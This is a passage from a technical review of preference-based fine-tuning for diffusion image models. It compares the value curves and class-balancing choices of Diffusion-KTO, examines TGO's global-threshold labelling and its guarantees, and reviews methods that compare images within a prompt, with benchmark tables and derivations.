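To test the curves on real images, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1-5 with each one and compared the mean PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts (3,500 by their count). The logistic curve scored highest, though they show the scores only in a chart.

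PickScore's connection to Pick-a-Pic is less of a problem here than in comparisons with outside models, because all three versions trained on the same data. Tuning matters more, because the curves differ little near $m=0$ but a great deal at $m=\pm4$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly images move between these regions. The paper describes a search for the best $\beta$ but not a separate search for each curve. If $\beta=5{,}000$ was the best setting for the logistic curve, it may have disadvantaged the concave curve by moving more images to large negative margins, where that curve gives mislabelled images the most weight.

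Ethayarajh and colleagues had already run a similar comparison on text, using the Zephyr model. They tested the identity function, $v(m)=m$, which has a constant slope, but did not test the convex curve. AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates, and all scores are in per cent.

| Loss | BBH | GSM8K | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, logistic curve | 52.6 | 53.5 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, concave curve | 43.2 | 42.5 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
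| KTO, identity | 6.1 | 42.0 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 7.8 |

Changing from the logistic to the concave curve lowered the score by 9.4 points on BBH and 11.0 on GSM8K but raised it by 5.4 on TydiQA. With the identity function, the BBH score dropped to 6.1. However, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 58.6 to 57.3, and the GSM8K score was close to that of the concave curve, so the model may have stopped giving answers in the format BBH requires rather than lost its general ability to reason.

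The most informative comparison is between the second and last rows. KTO with the concave curve scored within 2.5 points of DPO on all four tests, including TydiQA, where standard KTO did worse. Both losses use $\log\sigma$, but DPO uses pairs of texts, while KTO uses a label for each text. So in this experiment, the difference between standard KTO and DPO seems to come mostly from the curve and little from the use of single labels.

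That result may not generalise. BCO, the classifier loss that beat KTO in Jung and colleagues' tests, also applies $\log\sigma$ to single labels, so a concave curve can work well with binary labels.

Even if the logistic curve consistently gave the best results, this would not show that people value images that way. The curve's input is a small change in denoising error, which Kang and colleagues found tracked human choices no better than chance. The tests measure how well training works, and a bounded curve can help just by limiting the influence of any one example. Statisticians use bounded losses against outliers for the same reason, without any theory of human value. Testing the psychological claim would require asking people how much better or worse they find a series of images and fitting a curve to their answers. Li and colleagues conclude only that the logistic curve worked best in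 their experiments, and call the choice of value function an open question.

### Later tests on image models

Later work has not settled that question. Bai and colleagues report better results than earlier methods with TGO, which applies a classification loss similar to DPO's to single scored images, but TGO also changes how images are labeled and weighted.

*Implicit Preference Alignment for Human Image Animation* (2026) tracks the concave loss while training a model to animate people. Over 1,000 steps, the loss fell from 0.69 as the model learned to draw hands, then flattened after about step 600 as the slope approached zero. The paper presents the plateau as proof that the curve had saturated. But a loss can also level off because the model has little left to learn, and the training curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

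In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the original comparison. The gradient of Diffusion-DPO is the difference between two SFT gradients, the preferred image's minus the rejected image's, multiplied by the weight $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two images. They replaced this weight with other functions of $-m$, including the other two formulas from Diffusion-KTO, and rescaled each formula to run from 0 to 1 as its input goes from −5 to 5. On a subset of Pick-a-Pic v2, $\sigma$ reached a higher PickScore than either $\log\sigma(x)$ or $-\log\sigma(-x)$, and a clipped straight line did better still.

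Li, Xu and colleagues describe the ranking of the original three as consistent with Diffusion-KTO, but the two papers use the formulas differently. Diffusion-KTO uses $\sigma$ as the value function, and its slope is the weight. In *Linear-DPO*, $\sigma$ is the weight itself, which corresponds to the value function $\log\sigma(m)$, the concave curve that did worse in Diffusion-KTO. All four weights in the later test grow as the model ranks a pair more wrongly, so all four correspond to concave value functions. The test therefore doesn't show how well a curve that also gives very hard examples almost no weight would perform.

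It does provide some evidence about very easy examples. The straight-line weight is $0.5-0.2m$, with a ceiling of 1 and a floor $\eta$, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly keep a little influence. A small floor improved PickScore, with $\eta=0.01$ working best, but a larger one hurt. The logistic slope in Diffusion-KTO falls below 0.01 at a margin of about 4.6, so Diffusion-KTO may be discarding useful examples beyond that point. Adding the same floor to Diffusion-KTO would be safer for liked images than for disliked ones, where it would keep increasing the denoising error indefinitely.

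## Balancing liked against disliked images

Diffusion-KTO needs a label for every image, but Pick-a-Pic v2 records only which of two images a user chose. Li and colleagues count an image as liked if it won at least one comparison and as disliked otherwise. This rule gives 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images, so almost three-quarters of the training set is disliked. The weight of each group is a separate choice that affects whether the model mostly learns to imitate liked images or avoid disliked ones.

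### What a converted label means

Suppose a Pick-a-Pic user sees five pictures of a lighthouse, A to E, and each winner stays on screen for the next comparison. B beats A and C but loses to D, and D beats E. Li and colleagues' rule labels B and D as liked and A, C and E as disliked.

Ignoring ties, a losing image disappears at once, so every disliked image lost the only comparison it was in. New images also become less likely to win as the session goes on. If the images arrive in random order and the user's taste is consistent, the tenth image has a one in ten chance of beating the best of the previous nine, however good all ten are.

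A disliked image may therefore be a good picture that lost to a better one, unlike a picture that someone saw alone and gave a thumbs-down. Some disliked images are probably better than Stable Diffusion v1-5's usual output, because the dataset includes images from newer models such as variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The liked label is unreliable too, since one of the first two images has to win even if both are poor.

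Li and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that counts an image as liked only if it won every comparison. In the lighthouse example, only D would be liked, and B would be disliked despite winning two of its three comparisons. The looser rule gave a higher mean PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts, though they show this result only in a chart.

This is likely because the stricter rule trains the model to avoid images that users preferred to at least one alternative, and because it leaves fewer liked images to learn from. Leaving images like B out of training would help separate these effects, but Li and colleagues compared only the two rules.

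The number of liked examples seems to matter. Jindal and colleagues removed liked or disliked texts from the training data of their diffusion language model and adjusted the loss weights so that both classes kept the same total weight. Removing liked texts hurt performance much more than removing disliked ones.

### Loss weights and sampling rates

KTO balances the classes with the loss weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, while Diffusion-KTO uses the sampling rate $\gamma$. Let $n_D$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of liked and disliked images, and let $g_D$ and $g_U$ be the average gradients of the unweighted loss on each class. If a program draws images uniformly and weights their losses, the expected gradient is

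$$\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D\,g_D+\lambda_U\,n_U\,g_U}{n_D+n_U}$$

If it draws a liked image with probability $\gamma$ and leaves the losses unweighted, the expected gradient is

$$\gamma\,g_D+(1-\gamma)\,g_U$$

The two point in the same direction when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}$$

Li and colleagues found that $\gamma=0.8$ gave the highest PickScore. At this setting, liked images have four times the total weight of disliked ones. Each liked image also comes up $4\times690{,}538/237{,}530\approx11.6$ times as often as each disliked image, so uniform sampling would need $\lambda_D$ to be 11.6 times $\lambda_U$ to have the same effect.

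The equivalence holds only on average and for a fixed reference point. With uniform sampling, about 9 per cent of batches of eight would contain no liked images, so those updates would only push the model away from disliked images. Sampling at $\gamma=0.8$ almost never produces such a batch.

Sampling also changes the reference point if the program estimates it from the same batch. With scaled rewards of 2 for liked images and −2 for disliked ones, as in the earlier example, the batch average is 1.2 at $\gamma=0.8$. Under uniform sampling, the average is about −1, which the clamp raises to 0. The higher reference point raises the effective ratio of liked to disliked images from 4:1 to about 23:1.

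The published run made very little use of the disliked images. If it consisted of 80,000 draws, about 64,000 were of liked images and 16,000 of disliked ones. At least 97 per cent of the disliked images were never drawn.

### KTO's advice

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/\lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 3/2, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.6. They base this range on experiments in which a ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three datasets, whichever class was rarer, and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. They argue that favouring liked texts helps because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones. Favouring liked texts is the reverse of loss aversion, which would put more weight on the disliked examples. Diffusion-KTO's ratio of 4 is far above the recommended range.

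They also tested several values of $\lambda_D$ on the Zephyr model, keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1. UltraFeedback's pairs contain equal numbers of liked and disliked texts, so $\lambda_D$ is also the ratio of total weights. Scores are percentages.

| $\lambda_D$ | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before KTO | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
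| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Moving away from equal weights in either direction lowered the GSM8K and BBH scores, while MMLU and HumanEval changed little. A ratio of 2 erased most of KTO's gain on GSM8K. Even a ratio of 1.33, which is within the recommended range, lowered the BBH score by 7 points. The sweep stops at 2, so it doesn't show how text models would respond to the ratio of 4 that Diffusion-KTO uses.

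Ethayarajh and colleagues add that giving disliked examples more total weight may work better when avoiding bad output matters most, as in toxicity prevention. This can only help if harmful outputs are labelled as disliked. In Pick-a-Pic, an unsafe image counts as liked if a user preferred it, so more weight on the disliked class would not target unsafe images. When Li and colleagues ran a safety checker on images generated from the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, it flagged 5.4 per cent of Diffusion-KTO's images and 4.4 per cent of the original model's.

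### Pulling towards and pushing away

An update for a liked image reduces the error in the network's noise prediction, while an update for a disliked image amplifies the existing error. Only one prediction is correct, and the label doesn't indicate which of the infinitely many wrong ones would lead to a better picture.

The push away from a disliked image also grows as the prediction error grows. Suppose a prediction is off by 0.1, and each update shrinks this error by a fifth if the image is liked or increases it by a fifth if the image is disliked. After ten updates, the error is 0.011 for a liked image and 0.62 for a disliked one. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) derives the same unbounded growth for a loss that pushes a diffusion model away from a negative target, and warns that this term eventually dominates the positive one. In Diffusion-KTO, the falling slope of the value function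 eventually stops the growth.

The sampling rate determines how much of the push the pull cancels. Let $G_D$ and $G_U$ be the average gradients of the denoising error itself on liked and disliked images. Early in training, when all images have about the same slope, the model descends along

$$\gamma\,G_D-(1-\gamma)\,G_U=(2\gamma-1)\,\frac{G_D+G_U}{2}+\frac{G_D-G_U}{2}$$

The last term is the contrast between the two classes and doesn't depend on $\gamma$. The other term is ordinary denoising training on an even mixture of liked and disliked images, multiplied by $2\gamma-1$. So $\gamma$ only sets how much ordinary training is added to the contrast, and whether that training makes the model better or worse at denoising.

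| $\gamma$ | Total weight, liked to disliked | Weight per image, liked to disliked | Ordinary training, $2\gamma-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.256 (uniform sampling) | 0.34 | 1 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 11.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Liked only | Liked only | 1 |

With uniform sampling and equal loss weights, the model would get worse at denoising pictures in general, including whatever the liked and disliked images have in common. The ordinary training disappears at $\gamma=0.5$ and is substantial at 0.8. This may be why Diffusion-KTO works best with a higher ratio than KTO recommends. Zephyr had already been through SFT, but Diffusion-KTO starts from plain Stable Diffusion v1-5, which probably benefits from some ordinary training on pictures from newer generators.

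At $\gamma=1$, Diffusion-KTO becomes SFT with a weight on each image that falls as the model learns it. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the text equivalent by running KTO on liked examples alone. With $\beta$ at 0.01, where the value curve is close to a straight line, the results were similar to SFT's, with 1.5 per cent on GSM8K against 1.0 for SFT. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the GSM8K score was 12.5 per cent. The value curve can therefore make a difference even without disliked examples, so Diffusion-KTO's advantage over SFT may not come entirely from the disliked images.

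### When the push damages liked images

A model uses the same weights to denoise every image, so pushing it away from one image can make it worse at others. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Diffusion-SDPO* when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between preferred and rejected images widened as intended, but the denoising error rose on both. *Reg-DPO* (2025) describes the same failure in video models. *PrefPI* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of Diffusion-DPO were unstable, partly because the loss could fall just by raising the error on rejected samples.

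Fu and colleagues work out how much weight the rejected image can have before this happens. Write $a$ for the gradient of the error on the preferred image, $b$ for the gradient on the rejected one, and $\lambda$ for the weight on the push. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred image's error by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|a\|^2-\lambda\,a\cdot b\big)$$

If $a\cdot b$ is zero or negative, the push does no harm at any weight. If it is positive, the error on the preferred image stays level or falls only when

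$$\lambda\le\frac{\|a\|^2}{a\cdot b}$$

For example, let $a=(2,0)$ and $b=(3,1)$. Then $\|a\|^2=4$ and $a\cdot b=6$, so the limit is $4/6\approx 0.67$. Equal weights give a ratio of 1, which exceeds this limit, so the update makes the preferred image worse.

Computing these gradients over all the model's weights would take too much computation, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the predicted noise and lower the limit by a safety margin. They report better scores than standard preference training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and a newer model, Ovis-U1.

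Diffusion-KTO has no pairs, but we can apply the same condition to the class averages, with $a=G_D$, $b=G_U$ and $\lambda=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.8$ the weight on the push is 0.25, so the average error on liked images falls unless the component of $G_U$ along $G_D$ is more than four times as long as $G_D$. With uniform sampling the weight is 2.9, and the limit drops to about a third of $G_D$'s length. Both gradients come from denoising similar pictures, so they probably have similar lengths and directions. If they do, 0.8 leaves a wide margin, 0.5 leaves almost none, and uniform sampling would make the model worse at denoising liked images.

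A dislike also applies to the whole picture even if only part of it is bad. If someone dislikes a portrait because of a badly drawn hand, the update also pushes the model away from the face and the background. Pairing the disliked image with a liked one cancels some of this unwanted push. *Di3PO* (2026) builds pairs of images that are identical except in one region and adds the same noise to both, so the gradients from the identical regions nearly cancel and training concentrates on the region that differs.

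The cancellation is incomplete, however, because the network uses the whole image to predict each part of it. *DenseDPO* (2025) describes a test on 5,195 images with artificial blur in the centre. The denoising error was higher for the blurred version even in the regions without blur, where the two versions were identical, and more blur strengthened the effect. Since DPO pushes up the error on the rejected image, it would make the model worse in regions that had no flaws. Disliked images in Diffusion-KTO have no matching partner, so only liked images with similar faces and backgrounds can offset this damage.

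### Limiting the push

*Reg-DPO* adds an SFT term to the loss, which has much the same effect as raising $\gamma$. If liked and disliked images each have a weight of 0.5, adding SFT on liked images with a weight of 1.5 makes the ratio 2 to 0.5, the same 4:1 as in Diffusion-KTO. The two approaches differ later in training because the SFT term doesn't taper off with the value function.

Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, instead directly limit how far training pushes the model away from disliked examples. Their method applies a KTO-type loss to prompts, so an image counts as liked when paired with its own caption and as disliked when paired with a caption that a language model has altered. Without a limit, image quality declined after several hundred steps, which they attribute to the negative gradient.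 They therefore cap the denoising error in the disliked term at the reference model's error plus a fixed allowance. Once the error reaches the cap, that example stops contributing to the gradient.

So the flat end of the logistic curve may not be enough to keep training stable. But Xian and colleagues' test was harsher than Diffusion-KTO's. They used the same $\beta$ of 5,000, but their learning rate of $10^{-6}$ was ten times as high. They also showed the same picture with two similar captions, which makes the pull and the push overlap heavily.

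Text models can also fail when liked examples are very scarce. KTO still worked without 90 per cent of its liked texts after Ethayarajh and colleagues raised $\lambda_D$. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reports a test on Pythia-6.9B that discarded 99 per cent of the liked texts. With the $\beta$ that had worked best on the full dataset, KTO's win rate was 22.6 per cent, and the model repeated itself and wrote meaningless text. The paper's own method, PRO, did worse at first, with 5.6 per cent, and raising $\beta$ by a factor of 10 or 100 didn't solve the problem. Strengthening a separate regularizer in PRO raised its win rate to 57.2 per cent.

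### Which images to dislike

Xian and colleagues also tested ordinary Diffusion-KTO with three sources of disliked images. The liked images were high-quality pictures from other AI models, and training started from Stable Diffusion v1.5 after SFT on the same collection. The table gives PickScore win rates (%) against the original Stable Diffusion v1.5.

| Source of disliked images | HPS v2 prompts | PartiPrompts | Pick-a-Pic | Open Image Preferences |
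|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 76.3 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 80.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, altered prompt | 77.3 | 68.1 | 72.2 | 77.8 |
| SFT model, altered prompt | 80.3 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 82.6 |
| SFT model, original prompt | 80.8 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 82.6 |

Using the SFT model's own images as disliked examples improved the win rate by 2 to 6 points on every set of prompts. Using images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a much stronger generator, gave no consistent benefit. Their only fault was showing something slightly different from the prompt, so training pushed the model away from otherwise good pictures. Training on the SFT model's images pushed the model away from the kind of mistakes it makes.

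On the other scorers, the aesthetic win rate rose by 1 to 9 points with the SFT model's images, but the HPS v2 and ImageReward win rates changed by less than 4 points and sometimes fell. Three of the prompt sets also have only 400 or 500 prompts, so their win rates have a standard error of about 2 points. Still, the results suggest that Pick-a-Pic's disliked images are far from ideal for Stable Diffusion v1-5, because many come from newer models. Generating images with the model itself and asking people to mark the bad ones would probably make the dislikes more useful, but it would require collecting new feedback.

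### Likes and dislikes from real users

Li and colleagues point to the likes and dislikes that people already leave online, but the right balance for converted pairs may not suit such feedback. The share of likes depends partly on the interface. If a website makes liking easy and hides the dislike button, 95 per cent of its labels might be likes. Uniform sampling would then amount to $\gamma=0.95$, which is close to SFT, and a 4:1 balance would require a $\lambda_D$ about a fifth of $\lambda_U$. Treating images without a click as disliked would again penalize images that nobody had judged bad.

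One value of $\gamma$ for the whole dataset also can't correct for differences between users. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate 1,000 images, and Ana likes 900 of hers while Ben likes 100 of his. Nine-tenths of the liked images come from Ana and nine-tenths of the disliked ones from Ben. If Ana mostly requests landscapes and Ben mostly requests portraits, training will favour landscapes over portraits, even if both users would rank any set of images in the same order. Hard prompts cause a similar bias, because they attract dislikes however good the attempt. Sampling liked and disliked images in the same ratio for each user would remove the bias between Ana and Ben, but it would give each of Ben's likes nine times the weight of one of Ana's.

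## Making binary labels from scores with a threshold

Much image feedback comes as scores, such as star ratings from users or the output of an automatic scorer. Bai and colleagues' Threshold-Guided Optimization (TGO) turns each score into a like or a dislike using one cut-off for the whole dataset. It needs no preference pairs, and nothing in its loss comes from prospect theory.

### From the baseline to a cut-off

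TGO starts from the rule, derived earlier, that the best model makes an image more probable than the reference model does exactly when the image's reward exceeds the baseline for its prompt, $\tau^*(c)=\beta\log Z(c)$. If we knew this baseline, we could label a scored image correctly without comparing it to another.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), a paper on language models, explains why $Z(c)$ is so hard to estimate. $Z(c)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's outputs, and rare outputs with very high rewards dominate this average. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

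For normally distributed rewards with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$, the baseline is $\mu_c+s_c^2/2\beta$. It is lower for prompts the model handles badly, and it exceeds the average reward by an amount that depends on $\beta$.

Bai and colleagues replace $\tau^*(c)$ with a single number $\tau$, a percentile $p$ of all the scores in the dataset, and use the median by default. An image with score $s$ gets the label $l=1$ (liked) if $s\ge\tau$ and $l=0$ otherwise. This assumes that scores rise with the true reward and that one cut-off can serve every prompt. The loss is

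$$L_{\text{TGO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[W(s)\,\big(l\,\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)+(1-l)\,\log\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\big)\Big],\qquad W(s)=1+k\,|s-\tau|$$

where $h_\theta$ is the usual log-ratio and $W$ is a confidence weight, which gives images far from the cut-off more influence. (The paper writes $c$ for $k$, but $c$ is the prompt here.) For diffusion models, the log-probability is approximated by the negative squared error of the denoised prediction, divided by a temperature $T$ of 0.001. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss therefore multiplies a drop in error by 1,000.

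### How it differs from Diffusion-KTO

Apart from the confidence weight, TGO's loss is the BCO loss with its shift fixed at zero. Diffusion-KTO compares each image, inside the loss, with a reference point that moves during training, whereas TGO compares each image with a threshold once, before training, to assign its label. If the labels are right, zero is the correct dividing line for the log-ratio, so the loss doesn't need a noisy batch estimate of the reference point.

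TGO also uses the concave curve $\log\sigma$ instead of the logistic curve. The model therefore keeps learning from good images that it fits badly, but it also keeps learning from wrong labels, so TGO depends more on accurate labels.

A label also records only whether an image's score is above or below the baseline. In theory, the log-ratio should reach $(r-\tau^*)/\beta$, but TGO's loss on an image with a fixed label keeps falling as the log-ratio grows. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng et al., 2025) avoids this by using a similar classification loss to separate real images from those the reference model generates. The same image could come from either source, so the best log-ratio is finite. The method improved FID on ImageNet.

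### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose an automatic scorer rates five images for an easy prompt and five for a hard one, and the median of all ten scores is 0.27. We can find each prompt's own baseline by treating the scores as the true rewards, assuming the reference model produces its five images equally often, and setting $\beta$ to 0.01.

| Prompt | Scores | Own baseline | Liked with a cut-off of 0.27 | More probable under the best model |
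|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.328 | All five | 0.33 and 0.34 |
| Hard | 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.228 | None | 0.23 and 0.24 |

Five of the ten labels are wrong, which is no better than chance. The threshold has sorted the images by prompt, so the labels don't show which images are better for either prompt. Training on these labels would push the model away from every image it produces for the hard prompt, including the best ones.

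Scores can differ greatly between prompts. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the mean PickScore of the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 was 20.35 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts and 21.15 on PartiPrompts. This 0.80 gap is larger than the improvement any fine-tuning method made on the Pick-a-Pic prompts.

The way scorers are trained adds to the problem. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes PickScore and ImageReward as Bradley-Terry models, trained on people's choices between images. When both images in a comparison share a prompt, adding 0.1 to every score for that prompt leaves the training loss unchanged, so the choices do not determine whether 0.30 on one prompt is as good as 0.30 on another. Thresholding these scores is reasonable within one prompt but much less safe across prompts, although *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes scores of this kind as absolute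 and suitable for thresholding.

The example above is extreme because the two ranges don't overlap. Suppose instead that each score is the sum of a prompt's average and an image's own quality, both normally distributed, and that the correct baseline is the prompt's average. A median cut-off then gives the right label with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the standard deviation of image quality divided by that of the total score. If prompts and images vary equally, 75 per cent of the labels are right. If prompts vary twice as much as images, 65 per cent are right. So a global cut-off can still provide a useful signal, though a noisy one.

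### What the guarantees cover

Bai and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard regularity conditions, training converges to the minimum of the TGO loss, and that the average error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples. This doesn't show that the minimum is close to the best model under the original objective.

Proposition B.4 is meant to connect the two. It assumes that $s=g(r)+\xi$, where $g$ is an increasing function and $\xi$ is random noise. If $l^*$ is the label that the correct baseline would give, the proposition states that

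$$\Pr[l\neq l^*]=O\big(\varepsilon_\tau+\|\xi\|\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_\tau$ is the error in estimating the percentile, which falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and $\|\xi\|$ measures the size of the noise.

The two-prompt example contradicts this. The scores equal the rewards, so there is no noise. If we add more images in the same proportions, the median stays at 0.27 and the percentile error goes to zero. The bound then goes to zero, but half the labels remain wrong. The proof assumes that a label can be wrong only because of noise or an error in the percentile, which is true only if the chosen percentile matches the correct baseline for every prompt. A valid bound also needs a term for the probability that an image's score falls between the global cut-off and its own prompt's baseline, and this probability doesn't shrink with more data.

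Bai and colleagues acknowledge that one global threshold may be suboptimal when score distributions differ strongly between prompts, and that a separate threshold for each prompt could work better.

### The confidence weight and the scorer's scale

The default confidence setting is $k=5$, but its effect depends on the units of the score. With a scorer like the one in the example, an image 0.03 away from the cut-off has a weight of 1.15, so the weighting hardly matters. ImageReward scores typically run from −2 to +2, according to *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025), and an image 1 point from the cut-off has a weight of 6. Training with two scorers that rank every image identically would therefore produce different models. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before computing the weights would fix this.

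It would not fix the problem with prompts, because distance from the cut-off also reflects how hard the prompt is. Images for the hardest prompts get the lowest scores, so they count as the most certain dislikes.

On Pick-a-Pic v2, the weight may also change the balance between the classes. Bai and colleagues use aggregated win counts as scores there, with a cut-off at the median, and report the same split as Diffusion-KTO, with almost three-quarters of the images disliked. Their printed rule counts images at or above the median as liked, which should make at least half the images liked. The reported split does fit if the score is the number of wins, which has a median of zero, and only images above the median count as liked.

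In that case every disliked image has a weight of 1 and every liked image has a weight of at least 6. The ratio of total liked weight to total disliked weight is then at least 2.1, compared with 0.34 without the confidence weight. The minimum ratio is 0.69 with $k=1$ and 3.8 with $k=10$. This would explain why the default won 59 to 67 per cent of comparisons against $k=1$, depending on the scorer, but only 45 to 63 per cent against $k=10$. The confidence weight may help mostly because it gives liked images more weight, rather than because it gives more weight to images with confident scores.

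These ablations need some caution. By the paper's formulas, only the ratio $\beta/T$ affects the loss, so raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 should have the same effect as lowering $T$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$. Yet the default settings won 99.5 per cent of HPS v2 comparisons against the model with the higher $\beta$ and only 59.2 per cent against the one with the lower $T$. Either training is very unstable at that ratio or the code used $T$ differently from the formulas.

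### Changing the percentile

Bai and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 with five different percentiles. The table gives mean scores on the HPS v2 prompts.

| Percentile $p$ | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.20 | 0.286 | 29.68 | 0.672 | 5.59 |
| 0.3 | 21.37 | 0.299 | 29.92 | 0.711 | 5.63 |
| 0.5 | 21.43 | 0.294 | 30.17 | 0.751 | 5.61 |
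| 0.7 | 21.19 | 0.280 | 30.01 | 0.517 | 5.59 |
| 0.9 | 21.26 | 0.276 | 30.23 | 0.531 | 5.53 |

Results are similar at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but ImageReward falls sharply above 0.5. The two other prompt sets show the same general pattern. Bai and colleagues say this is because a low threshold lets in weak positives and a high one leaves too few positives.

Changing the percentile also changes the balance between the classes, so the sweep can't show which of the two changes matters. With $p=0.9$ and no ties, 90% of the images would be labeled disliked. The earlier gradient argument implies that this should make the model worse at denoising in general. The model still scored far above the original Stable Diffusion v1.5, whose mean ImageReward was 0.138, so either training drew from the two classes more evenly or the argument leaves out something important.

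About 74 per cent of the images have no wins, so if the scores are win counts, these images tie at zero and every percentile threshold up to 0.7 gives the same labels. The drop in ImageReward from 0.751 to 0.517 would then be between two runs with identical labels. It seems more likely that the sweep used a different score, but without knowing which one, the finding that the median works best is hard to apply elsewhere.

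### The test on 10,000 prompts

For a test closer to the intended use, Bai and colleagues collected 10,000 prompts from the internet, generated images with the model they were about to train, and scored them with reward models. Each prompt had a single score. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 and Meissonic, a generator that fills in masked pieces of an image. TGO and SFT ran for 78 updates of 128 images each, which for TGO is about one pass through the data. SFT used only the liked images. The table gives mean scores on the HPS v2 prompts.

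| Model | Training | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | None | 0.2454 | 20.80 | 0.141 | 5.43 |
| | SFT | 0.2506 | 20.72 | 0.235 | 5.49 |
| | TGO | 0.2618 | 20.90 | 0.352 | 5.60 |
| Meissonic | None | 0.2810 | 21.83 | 0.823 | 5.77 |
| | SFT | 0.2912 | 21.91 | 0.922 | 5.80 |
| | TGO | 0.2915 | 21.94 | 0.937 | 5.83 |

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, TGO more than doubled SFT's gain in ImageReward. On Meissonic, SFT alone produced 86 per cent of TGO's gain in ImageReward and 97 per cent of its gain in HPS v2.1, so the disliked images and the confidence weight added little.

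With one score per prompt, the training data never includes both a better and a worse image for the same prompt. The model can learn only from differences between images across prompts, perhaps picking up a general look that scores well. The improvement on both models shows that such labels can be useful even though they mix image quality with prompt difficulty. There was no run with a separate threshold for each prompt, so it's unclear how much this mixing weakens the results. If the scorer that supplied the labels was also one of the four used for evaluation, the gain on that scorer partly reflects training on the same score.

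### Methods that compare within a prompt

Matrenok and colleagues remove the prompt's effect by changing the score. They generate several outputs per prompt with the reference model and replace each score with the share of these outputs that score no higher. In the example, the five images for each prompt would have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, whether the prompt is easy or hard. When the original scores are continuous, the new ones are uniformly distributed over the reference model's output, so the constant is the same for every prompt:

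$$Z=\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

A single global cut-off is then exactly right, but it generally isn't the median. The correct cut-off is 0.54 at $\beta=1$ and 0.77 at $\beta=0.1$, so at $\beta=0.1$ only the top 23 per cent of outputs should become more probable. Matrenok and colleagues know $Z$, so they can train each log-ratio towards its correct value without using labels. On LeetCode programming problems, a model trained with their method passed 32.7 per cent of tests, compared with 30.2 per cent for DPO and 20.9 per cent for the starting model. Applying the method to images would require generating and scoring extra images for every prompt.

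*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison during training. It generates several images for a prompt with a recent copy of the model, subtracts their mean score from each image's score, and rescales the result to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, which acts as a soft label. If a difference of 0.02 from the mean is enough to reach either end of the scale, the five images for each of the two prompts have labels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

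Their loss also gives the push away from bad images a definite end point. Let $d$ be the difference between the new and old models' velocity predictions, let $e$ be the difference between the true velocity and the old prediction, and let $b$ be a constant. The loss for one image is

$$r\,\|b\,d-e\|^2+(1-r)\,\|b\,d+e\|^2$$

which is smallest at $d=(2r-1)\,e/b$. A good image moves the prediction towards the true velocity, a bad one moves it the same distance the other way, and an average one leaves it unchanged. In Diffusion-KTO and TGO, by contrast, the error on a disliked image has no target value.

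This method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, an automatic test of whether objects, counts and colours match the prompt, from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. FlowGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on the sampler's steps, took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. GenEval was also the training reward, and the starting score was low partly because the model ran without guidance. Zheng and colleagues found that training on good images alone made the model collapse. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity.

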